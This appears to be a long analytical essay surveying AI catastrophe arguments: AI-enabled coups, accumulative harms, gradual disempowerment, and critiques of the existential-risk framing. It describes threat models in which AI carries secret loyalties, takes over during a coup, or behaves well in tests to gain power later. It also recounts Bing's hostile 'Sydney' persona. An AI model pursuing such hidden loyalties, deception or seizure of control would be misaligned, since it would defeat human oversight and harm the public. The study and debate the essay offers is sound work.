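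In *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider how AI might remove this obstacle. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discussed the idea on a podcast with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, beginning with how people stage coups without AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar develops the idea into a wider account of how a few people might gain control over all the important decisions, and describes three routes to that control.

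The most direct route is a power grab. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene. With AI troops, plotters might not have to persuade anyone. A government could train military systems to obey its leader rather than the law. A company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which could then pass it on to every later generation of AI they helped design. Hackers could also take over many weapons at once. Hadshar also considers a group whose AI is so superior that it could outwit a whole country, though she admits that this sounds like science fiction.

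A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong about the paper, points out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, with no easy way to use people as a check. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup could become an AI takeover. This risk might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could bring about the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

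Economic forces could concentrate power without a coup. Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, since healthy workers pay more tax and contented ones are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would lose little by neglecting its voters. Elections would continue, but events might move so quickly that a vote every few years made little difference.

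One company or country might also outgrow the rest. According to Hadshar, no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income. A company that reached 1 per cent and then grew by 50 per cent a year, while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, would have 99 per cent after about 25 years. But it would need land, minerals and customers, and governments could tax it or break it up long before then. Hadshar thinks this route is possible only for someone with privileged access to the most powerful AI who made a very determined effort. She is similarly unsure whether the first to reach the resources of outer space could keep them.

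Hadshar's remaining route is epistemic interference, meaning damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Some of it could be deliberate, such as secrecy about what AI can do, or a campaign to win over legislators one at a time with tailored arguments and offers of help. It could also happen without anyone planning it, if events move too fast to follow or if AI advisers favour the companies that built them because of something unnoticed in their training. Hadshar doubts that interference alone would be enough to hand power to a few people, and says researchers have studied it less than the other routes.

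Hadshar is most concerned about the three in combination. Money buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. People who control a government can enrich themselves and decide what the public hears, and a confused public is less able to stop either. She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex, whose AI learns to do AI research in 2029. The US government, fearing China, places all AI development under a council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies its AI advisers. The president later tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival. The council's economic models predict collapse, people's own AI assistants tell them that the merger is in the national interest, and the attempt to block it is quietly dropped without anyone needing to send in troops.

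Hadshar lists several reasons why power might stay widely distributed. AI may turn out less capable than she fears, and competition may leave many groups with good systems. Existing laws may stop power from concentrating. AI could even strengthen democracy by making it easier to find out what citizens want. Perhaps the best of her reasons is that nearly everyone who is powerful now has something to lose. Presidents, generals and billionaires have strong motives to stop any one group from getting too far ahead, and for now they have the means, provided they realise in time what is happening.

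Whether they could do so depends partly on Caplan's old point about monopolies, that secrets leak and competitors copy each other. But Hadshar describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next. Even if rivals can copy every advance within six months, a lead that would ordinarily mean a slightly better product might then be enough to overwhelm everyone else. Nobody knows whether such an explosion will happen, and much of the case for rapid concentration of power depends on it.

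Even if Hadshar is right about the danger, trying to prevent it could make things worse. Warnings may give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a scramble in which each group tries to seize it before another does. Stricter government supervision of AI companies could protect the public from those companies but leave people more exposed to abuse by officials. Concentrated power might also have some benefits, since a single developer would not be tempted to neglect safety to keep ahead of competitors. Hadshar replies that the struggle to become that developer could itself be very dangerous.

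Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares the concern. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, takes its theme from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, quotes Amodei's warning that people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* counts the passages about authoritarians seizing power and about swarms of "millions or billions" of armed drones among the most troubling.

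In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains how AI could suddenly give someone enormous power while bypassing the usual democratic checks. AI is improving so quickly that a seizure of power might come as a surprise. An automated drone army might carry out an unlawful order that trained soldiers might refuse. He wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers.

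His critics find this hard to reconcile with his business. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that Claude runs on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants. It suggests that Amodei's products could strengthen autocracy at home while he tries to defend democracy from enemies abroad. The law library's writer complains that he treats the commercial race as beyond anyone's control, when people like him choose to take part in it. These criticisms do not refute his account of how a coup might work. But his position does not make him a good judge of how likely one is, because that judgment takes more than knowledge of AI.

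### How likely it is, and whether it would be as bad

Few of these writers say that permanent rule is probable. In an Econlib post (2008), Caplan described a world totalitarian order as "probably more likely than most people think", but put the probability at only 5 per cent. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, describes such outcomes as not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. However, it does not dismiss them. Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very concerning, but gives no overall probability.

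Finnveden and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect lock-in of some kind. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 1 per cent a century, the probability would be above 99.99 per cent after 100,000 years. Rulers might also choose stability out of self-interest, because AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that anyone who wanted to stay safe for a normal lifetime would have to make society far more stable. However, the argument shows only that some state will probably become permanent, and that state could be a lasting democracy or extinction.

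Permanent tyranny is a much narrower possibility. A small group would have to gain decisive power in one country and extend it to the world before rivals caught up. Its AI systems would have to keep obeying it, and its members would have to want their rule to outlive them. All of this could happen, and success at one stage would make the next easier. But there is better evidence that a world regime could last for a very long time than that anyone will create one.

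Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He quotes a speech from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in which a party official promises a world that will grow more merciless as it refines itself. Hadshar thinks people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and that even decent rulers might neglect everyone else once nobody could remove them. She cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, as an example of unchecked power.

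Yet complete security might make rulers less brutal. Dictators torture dissidents and censor newspapers largely because they fear losing power, and a ruler nobody could overthrow would have less reason to do either. Caplan makes a similar point about drugs or genetic engineering that produced an obedient population. With AI doing the work, people might live in greater comfort than the richest do today, if the rulers allowed it. Hadshar does not find these arguments very persuasive, since rulers can be cruel out of spite or fanaticism, but she accepts that the future might still turn out all right.

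In a comfortable world of this kind, much of the loss would be harder to see. People would have no say in how they were governed, and fewer ways of life might survive. The rulers' moral mistakes could also last indefinitely. Hadshar asks readers to imagine the Romans making their moral blind spots permanent. Under a Roman regime with AGI, slavery might never have ended, and free citizens might have gone on thinking their society was just.

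## The view that smaller harms add up to a catastrophe

An AI takeover or a coup requires a system or a group of people to try to seize control. Some researchers think humanity could lose its future without any such attempt. People who put survival first treat disinformation, unemployment and political division as risk factors for some other catastrophe. On the accumulative view, harms of this size could build on one another until together they amounted to a catastrophe.

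Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, hypothesizes that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which individually trivial emissions of greenhouse gas add up to a significant total. She objects to treating social harms and existential risks as separate subjects. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to speak openly about AI, said in an interview that his worries "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of bias in AI, whose concerns he did not think "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh answers that harms like the ones Gebru studies could become existentially serious if enough of them accumulated.

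### How the two pathways differ

On the decisive pathway, the disturbance comes from a single superintelligent system, as in the takeover argument. It spreads to almost everything, because the system can use any network it reaches and each gain makes the next one easier. Nothing limits the system the way hunger limits predators that eat too many of their prey, so catastrophe comes quickly.

On the accumulative pathway, many AI systems, most of them far from superintelligent, cause disturbances. Each affects its own part of society, such as a stock exchange or a city's power supply, and the damage spreads to other parts through specific links. Society recovers from some of the damage, which is why Kasirzadeh draws the path as a zigzag. But society becomes less able to correct itself, until a shock it would once have absorbed makes one part after another fail.

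Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a similar contrast and offers a small historical precedent. On 6 May 2010, one very large sell order set off a wave of selling by automated trading programs. American share prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, with almost $1 trillion of value lost at the lowest point. Traders had taken years to hand so much of the market over to software, so the crash is a good example of a slow change making a sudden failure possible. But the market recovered quickly, and supporters of the accumulative hypothesis need to explain why such recoveries would eventually stop.

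### An imagined collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh uses a thought experiment set in 2040 to try to show how smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms in it. It is not a forecast, and she made up its figures.

By 2040, AI assistants run homes, offices and cities, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Manipulation is so common that people can hardly hold a public debate. Propaganda adapts to each person's reactions, and people who fall for it once become easier to influence again. A message that seems to come from a friend may be fake. Criminals break in through household devices, networks of hijacked machines attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs.

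Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves because somebody might be watching. Few still trust the institutions that govern them. The economy is unstable too. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. An American and a Chinese bloc run separate financial and technological systems, and smaller countries have to join one or the other. AI systems also infringe people's rights by singling some out for suspicion, often without explanation.

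Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already fragile, and riots follow. After years of fakes, people are unwilling to believe one another, so efforts to restore order fail. AI systems in hospitals and communications make mistakes that were minor in normal times but are now serious. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

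The scenario makes the hypothesis much easier to understand, and parts of it are persuasive. For example, a public that no longer believes official warnings would probably cope worse with a long blackout than one that does. But a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is unclear how much of the collapse is due to the earlier harms. The engineered germs could also kill enormous numbers of people even without unemployment or distrust. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be right, but comparing two very uncertain stories doesn't show how likely either is.

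### Whether the collapse would be final, and whether anyone could foresee it

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life almost everywhere.

The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but the same connections also carried vaccines, and most of the disrupted activity resumed. A stronger form of her reply is that a global collapse might leave no intact neighbour to preserve knowledge or send help, whereas when the western Roman empire fell, the eastern half carried on and much of the world was hardly affected. But the survivors of a global collapse would still have farmland, libraries and perhaps thousands of years in which to rebuild.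 The collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if all their attempts failed, and the scenario doesn't cover whether they would.

She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. She replies that the complexity is real, and that admitting it tells people what to monitor. She wants separate bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Researchers could also simulate how the harms interact. This is a sensible research programme, but she leaves others to find the danger thresholds, and until someone does, almost any series of bad events will seem to fit the hypothesis.

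In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain why harms that build up gradually will be hard to find. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, yet the user may come to trust fewer and fewer people. A safety test that examines one reply at a time would find nothing wrong. If the user does become isolated, it may be unclear whether the assistant caused this or the user turned to it because they were already lonely. Averaging results over many users could also hide harm to a few.

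Li and colleagues do not treat heavy use as harm in itself. People who keep returning to an assistant may be learning something, and studies of AI companions have found short-term reductions in loneliness. Measuring accumulating harm therefore requires defining harm in advance and comparing, over a long period, people who use AI differently.

### How people could lose influence without a collapse

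Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which nothing has to break down. They begin with why large institutions serve people as well as they do. Institutions do so partly because people put deliberate pressure on them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But institutions also need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

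The economy and the people in it depend on each other. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer has earned money too. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would tend to lose to companies that did not. A human accountant takes years to train, but an AI system can run in a thousand offices as soon as there are computers for it. Students who expected AI to replace them would have less reason to train, which would speed up the change.

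People would not necessarily see a warning in their wages. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, pay rises while machines take over some tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, but then collapses before automation is complete. There may also be a long period in which people and AI work together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that such teams could outcompete people working alone even if their output reflected human values less well. For example, an editor who accepts most of an AI assistant's suggestions still has a job but may have less influence on what readers see.

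Culture has also depended on people, because an idea could spread only if people believed it and passed it on. Communities with ruinous beliefs tended to lose out to others. This put a rough limit on how much harm an idea could do. AI systems can write, recommend and increasingly read material, so an idea might spread among them even if it harms people. An early and fairly harmless case is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

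*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole decline begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It treats social media as proof that algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. Li and colleagues use the same history more cautiously, to identify mechanisms to test.

Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A state that no longer needed either would have less reason to provide schooling or political rights. Hadshar also argues this, but she mainly worries that a few people will take control. Kulveit and colleagues think control might pass to AI systems, or that competition might drive events with nobody in charge.

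Their best evidence comes from rentier states, where income from sources such as oil makes governments less dependent on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxes on AI, makes the same comparison but says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent much of the oil money on public services. The comparison is more convincing about power than about living standards, since citizens of both monarchies have little say in government.

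Norway is harder for the theory to explain. It has large oil revenues and remains a strong democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil. Other countries might preserve their democracies in the same way. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff hospitals, run ministries and defend the borders, and there is no existing example of a government that needs its people for almost nothing.

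### Why losses in one area could speed losses in the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which a government might restrain the economy, or public opinion might restrain the government, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and popular attitudes. AI companies that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, and use the resulting laws and attitudes to replace more workers.

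Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose automation put most people out of work, and voters persuaded the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The income would keep people from starving, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would depend on AI companies for its revenue. *Position* calls for such taxes to be in place before governments lose their reasons to help, which might make the law easier to pass but would not remove the dependence. Similarly, a government that regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation would gain more power over what they could read.

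People who rely on shares in AI companies rather than on the state could still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs, though many aristocrats went on living very comfortably. The paper calls this relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence declines. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that this could end in extinction. It cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance that a gradual handover to AGI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent, a personal judgement that little data could support or refute.

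Under relative disempowerment, the power stays on, the economy grows and crime may even fall, unlike in the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI systems for advice on what the law is and how to change it. The loss of control need not have a trigger or a date on which it becomes complete. A monitoring system designed to detect blackouts, riots and bank failures could therefore miss it.

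Sienicki and Sienicki add that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Voters who had ignored politics for twenty years but could still vote the government out would not be permanently disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that people would lose influence than that they could never regain it. They argue that a country which gave up some of AI's benefits to keep its people in charge would fall behind countries that did not. This would make recovery harder, but it would be impossible only if no group of countries could agree to give up those benefits together.

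The argument also applies if every AI system obeys its instructions. A company's AI could raise profits and a ministry's AI could cut costs, both as instructed, while the combined result suited almost nobody. But obedient AI might also help ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent a person's interests and keep up with automated business. Such a delegate might warn a trade union about a new law in time for the union to oppose it. The researchers still conclude that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and expect taxes and human oversight rules to be mostly stopgaps.

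### Resistance, conflict and changes of mind

The most direct criticism of Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues comes from Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that both accounts include feedback that makes harm worse but leave out feedback that counteracts it, such as protest, new laws or a change in what people think AI is for. As a result, it says, society in their scenarios slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition.

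Jedlička thinks people respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail. Similarly, fear of AI could change how governments and companies develop it well before AI does the things people fear. He calls a strong enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control.

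Jedlička can draw on many historical examples of workers resisting new machines. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The workers threatened today are often highly skilled and may be better organised. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers might soften the shock, while China's government could restrict AI for its own reasons.

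He somewhat overstates his case. The zigzag path Kasirzadeh describes includes recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but expect automated surveillance and policing to make it less effective. His examples can also support their arguments. The British government used soldiers to suppress the Luddites, and with an automated force it would not have had to worry that the soldiers might sympathise with them. Hollywood writers had leverage when they went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, because the studios still needed them.

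But Jedlička is right that an account of society that leaves out organised opposition is missing something important. Resistance could stop the decline, or it could turn into the sort of violence that Kasirzadeh fears. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well. Societies have escaped earlier technological traps, but none of those traps involved machines that might be cleverer than the people resisting them.

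### What the reactions of 2026 constrain

Events in 2026 give some support to Jedlička's claim that people will not stay passive. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Amodei called in September for a global slowdown in advanced AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. President Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said that the United States could not let China take the lead. His response is a fair example of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

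Later that month, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House. According to a White House statement quoted by Sputnik, the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors and produce a timetable for technical controls on their models by the end of December. They also agreed to produce minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Tam, in *United States*, a survey of American rules for AI developers, classes the accord as voluntary. When Tam wrote, Congress had several proposals for compulsory audits and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but had not passed any of them.

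Voluntary steps may still change behaviour, since a company that breaks a public promise looks bad. A letter from worried employees can also embarrass their employer. But the employees cannot enforce their demands, and a laboratory that pauses its own training can resume at any time.

State laws do bind companies. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases, and the state's attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the rules. Illinois adopted a similar law in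 July and will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the state's governor, JB Pritzker, accused many federal politicians of being captive to special interests. His charge is partisan, but it matches how Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to weaken regulation.

On 18 November, California's government published recommendations for stronger laws, including continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as proposals, so they are not yet binding.

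The laws in force or about to take effect mostly require developers to disclose information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties could help prevent a sudden disaster, and incident reports would provide some of the data that Kasirzadeh's monitors would need. But a developer could obey all three laws while its customers replaced half their staff with AI, or while millions of people came to rely on its chatbot for political advice. The reactions of 2026 show that resistance exists and can produce binding rules within a year or two, but so far the rules hardly address the gradual loss of influence.

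### Repair against amplification

Some simple arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it squeezes many different harms into a single quantity called stress:

next year's stress = this year's stress × (1 − repair + amplification) + new harm

Repair is the fraction of existing stress that a society removes each year, for example by retraining workers or passing a good law. Amplification is the fraction by which existing stress increases itself each year, as when unemployment makes people distrust the government and that distrust blocks help for the unemployed. Suppose new harm is 1 unit a year, repair is 0.30 and stress starts at zero.

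| Amplification | Stress after 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 | Levels off at 5 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 18.5 | Levels off at 20 |
| 0.35 | 5.5 | 33.1 | 209 | Never levels off |

If repair is larger than amplification, stress levels off at each year's new harm divided by the difference between the two. If amplification is larger, stress grows without limit, even though no year adds more new harm than the year before.

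A society can be in danger even after stress stops rising. Suppose it collapses if stress reaches 25. A society that has settled at 5 could absorb a sudden shock of 19, but one that has settled at 20 would collapse after a shock of 5. The shock corresponds to Kasirzadeh's triggering event, and the example explains why she thinks small harms deserve attention before anything dramatic happens.

The model unrealistically keeps both rates fixed. Jedlička expects people to respond more strongly as things get worse. If repair rose to 0.40 once stress passed 10, stress would level off at 20 even with an amplification of 0.35. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, fear that people will become less able to respond as institutions stop needing them. If repair fell from 0.30 to 0.20, an amplification of just 0.25 would make stress grow forever.

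Nobody has measured either rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little concrete evidence on whether measures to make society more resilient to AI work, so any figure for repair is largely guesswork. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recommends continuously monitoring AI's effects on society, rather than certifying a system once, and being ready to restrict uses that turn out badly. That would help, but the early years might be hard to interpret, because after five years the society that will level off at 20 and the one that will never level off differ by only one unit.

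## The view that the existential framing is mistaken

Kasirzadeh broadens the idea of existential risk to include slower harms. Other critics think the idea itself is harmful, and they raise two independent objections. Some object that a small group of researchers has written its own values into the definition and then claimed to speak for humanity. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope, and think that emergency plans for a superintelligence would leave society worse off.

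### Whose values define a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, accept that people should study human extinction but object to how most researchers have done it. They trace the dominant approach to Bostrom's early papers and call it "techno-utopian". It combines transhumanism, which values the lives that technologically enhanced successors might lead, with total utilitarianism, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever exists. It also includes strong longtermism, the claim that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

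On this approach, a catastrophe is bad mainly because of the future value it destroys. If people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without much new technology, Bostrom's definition would put that future in the same broad category as a nuclear war that kills everyone, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree with this classification.

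Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are unusual is suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, about 90 per cent from men, with a median age in the early thirties. Neither survey measures public opinion, and they admit that nobody knows how many people outside the association would share its members' views.

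Ord tries to keep his own values out of the definition by leaving humanity's "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then take its time over a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order is wrong, because nobody can tell whether humanity is safe from dystopia without first deciding which societies count as dystopias. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because he states his transhumanist values openly and readers can see what they are rejecting. They also complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, when it also covers collapse and dystopia.

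These judgements have practical consequences, because measures against a catastrophe can themselves be dangerous. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which death tolls were higher where governments had used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, but it gives little support to the idea that emergency powers save lives. Cremer and Kemp fear that the threat of extinction would be an even better excuse for such powers, and that proposals for mass surveillance could help create the dystopias their supporters want to avoid.

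Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the study of existential risk in two. Scientists would study what could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction, while philosophers and the public would debate why extinction would be bad and what kinds of society are worth having. Researchers would state their moral and factual assumptions, and the field would recruit people with a wider range of values. Assemblies of ordinary citizens would deliberate on policies before governments adopted them.

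Their case for assemblies draws partly on theoretical work and computer modelling by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group of individually better ones. This is fairly indirect evidence of how citizens would handle AI. Real assemblies on climate change, which have recommended far-reaching policies, are more relevant. But no assembly can consult people who will be born in 500 years, and its members might neglect those people's interests.

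Defenders of existential risk research have some good replies. An unpopular moral view may still be correct, as Cremer and Kemp concede. Much of the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on total utilitarianism, since most moral views condemn the death of everyone alive. Greaves observed that the fear of a totalitarian takeover doesn't depend on it either. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with a list of dystopias that most theories of value would reject. That list would surely include a permanent world tyranny, but it might not include a contented society that had stopped inventing things. Their criticism therefore weakens the case for Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation more than the case for fearing lasting rule by a few.

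Their claim that the field rarely asks how to stop dangerous technologies is less convincing, because Yudkowsky called for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development in 2023.

### What the numbers leave out

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp think that calculations of the expected value of future lives produce false precision. In one such calculation, if 10^16 future lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation, more than any hospital or court case could match.

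Critics of the existential framing start with its probabilities. Researchers can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but they cannot observe how often AGI destroys civilisation. They instead ask experts for their opinions and put the answers into the same formula they would use for an observed frequency, so the result looks like a measurement although its main input is a guess.

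Müller and Spielkamp also argue that the calculation is not neutral, because it favours whatever can be counted and multiplied. It appears neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction. A person's right not to face discrimination from an algorithm does not become trivial because the number on the other side is very large. On a view such as Kant's, human dignity is not a quantity that larger quantities can outweigh.

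Cremer and Kemp make a related objection with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers someone 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for their wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if the promise is large enough, a strict expected-value calculation favours handing over the wallet. Researchers usually reply that AI is different because the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. This seems right, since someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they and everyone they know will be killed can justify their alarm without appealing to future generations. But the reply then depends on the 10 per cent figure, and the critics distrust estimates of that kind.

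Müller and Spielkamp also object to where attention and money go. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They think AI companies find distant catastrophes convenient because talking about them costs nothing now, whereas talking about working conditions or the water used by data centres might. They may be partly right, but concern about catastrophe has since led to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which companies cannot simply ignore.

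Müller and Spielkamp also describe a path to disaster that they think longtermists neglect. Violations of human rights weaken democracy, a weakened democracy fails to coordinate, and society cannot respond when a serious threat arrives. They accept that showing how far this neglect goes would take empirical research. The path would fit easily into Ord's account of risk factors, and they note that the longtermist philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse include AI-enabled autocracy among the "grand challenges" ahead. So the framework can include political harms, even if its users have given them too little weight. Experimenters have begun to test whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns.

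AlgorithmWatch prefers work that can find specific failures. For example, it examined AI companies' safeguards against election misinformation during regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. It also develops assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights. This work could protect people now and might help preserve institutions for later, but it would probably not reveal much about whether a future system would try to escape human control.

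### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more optimistic criticism in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society over decades and through institutions that people control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

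They separate inventing better AI methods from making useful products, and both from the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

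Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever AI could do serious harm.

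Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about where control should come from. They would try to stop capable systems from gaining great power, rather than rely on giving a powerful system the right goals. Engineers can give a program access only to what it needs, monitor what it does and make it stop automatically when it passes a safety limit. Stock exchanges adopted new limits of this kind after the flash crash of 2010.

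Narayanan and Kapoor think markets will often reward such caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been relatively careful and has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than an injury to a car. Manipulation and the loss of trust in institutions look much more like the harms of social media than like car crashes, so the record of self-driving cars offers little reassurance about them.

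Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. The argument works well for a system that misunderstands instructions, but less well for one that behaves properly in tests in order to gain power later. They treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that investigators can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to help detect it.

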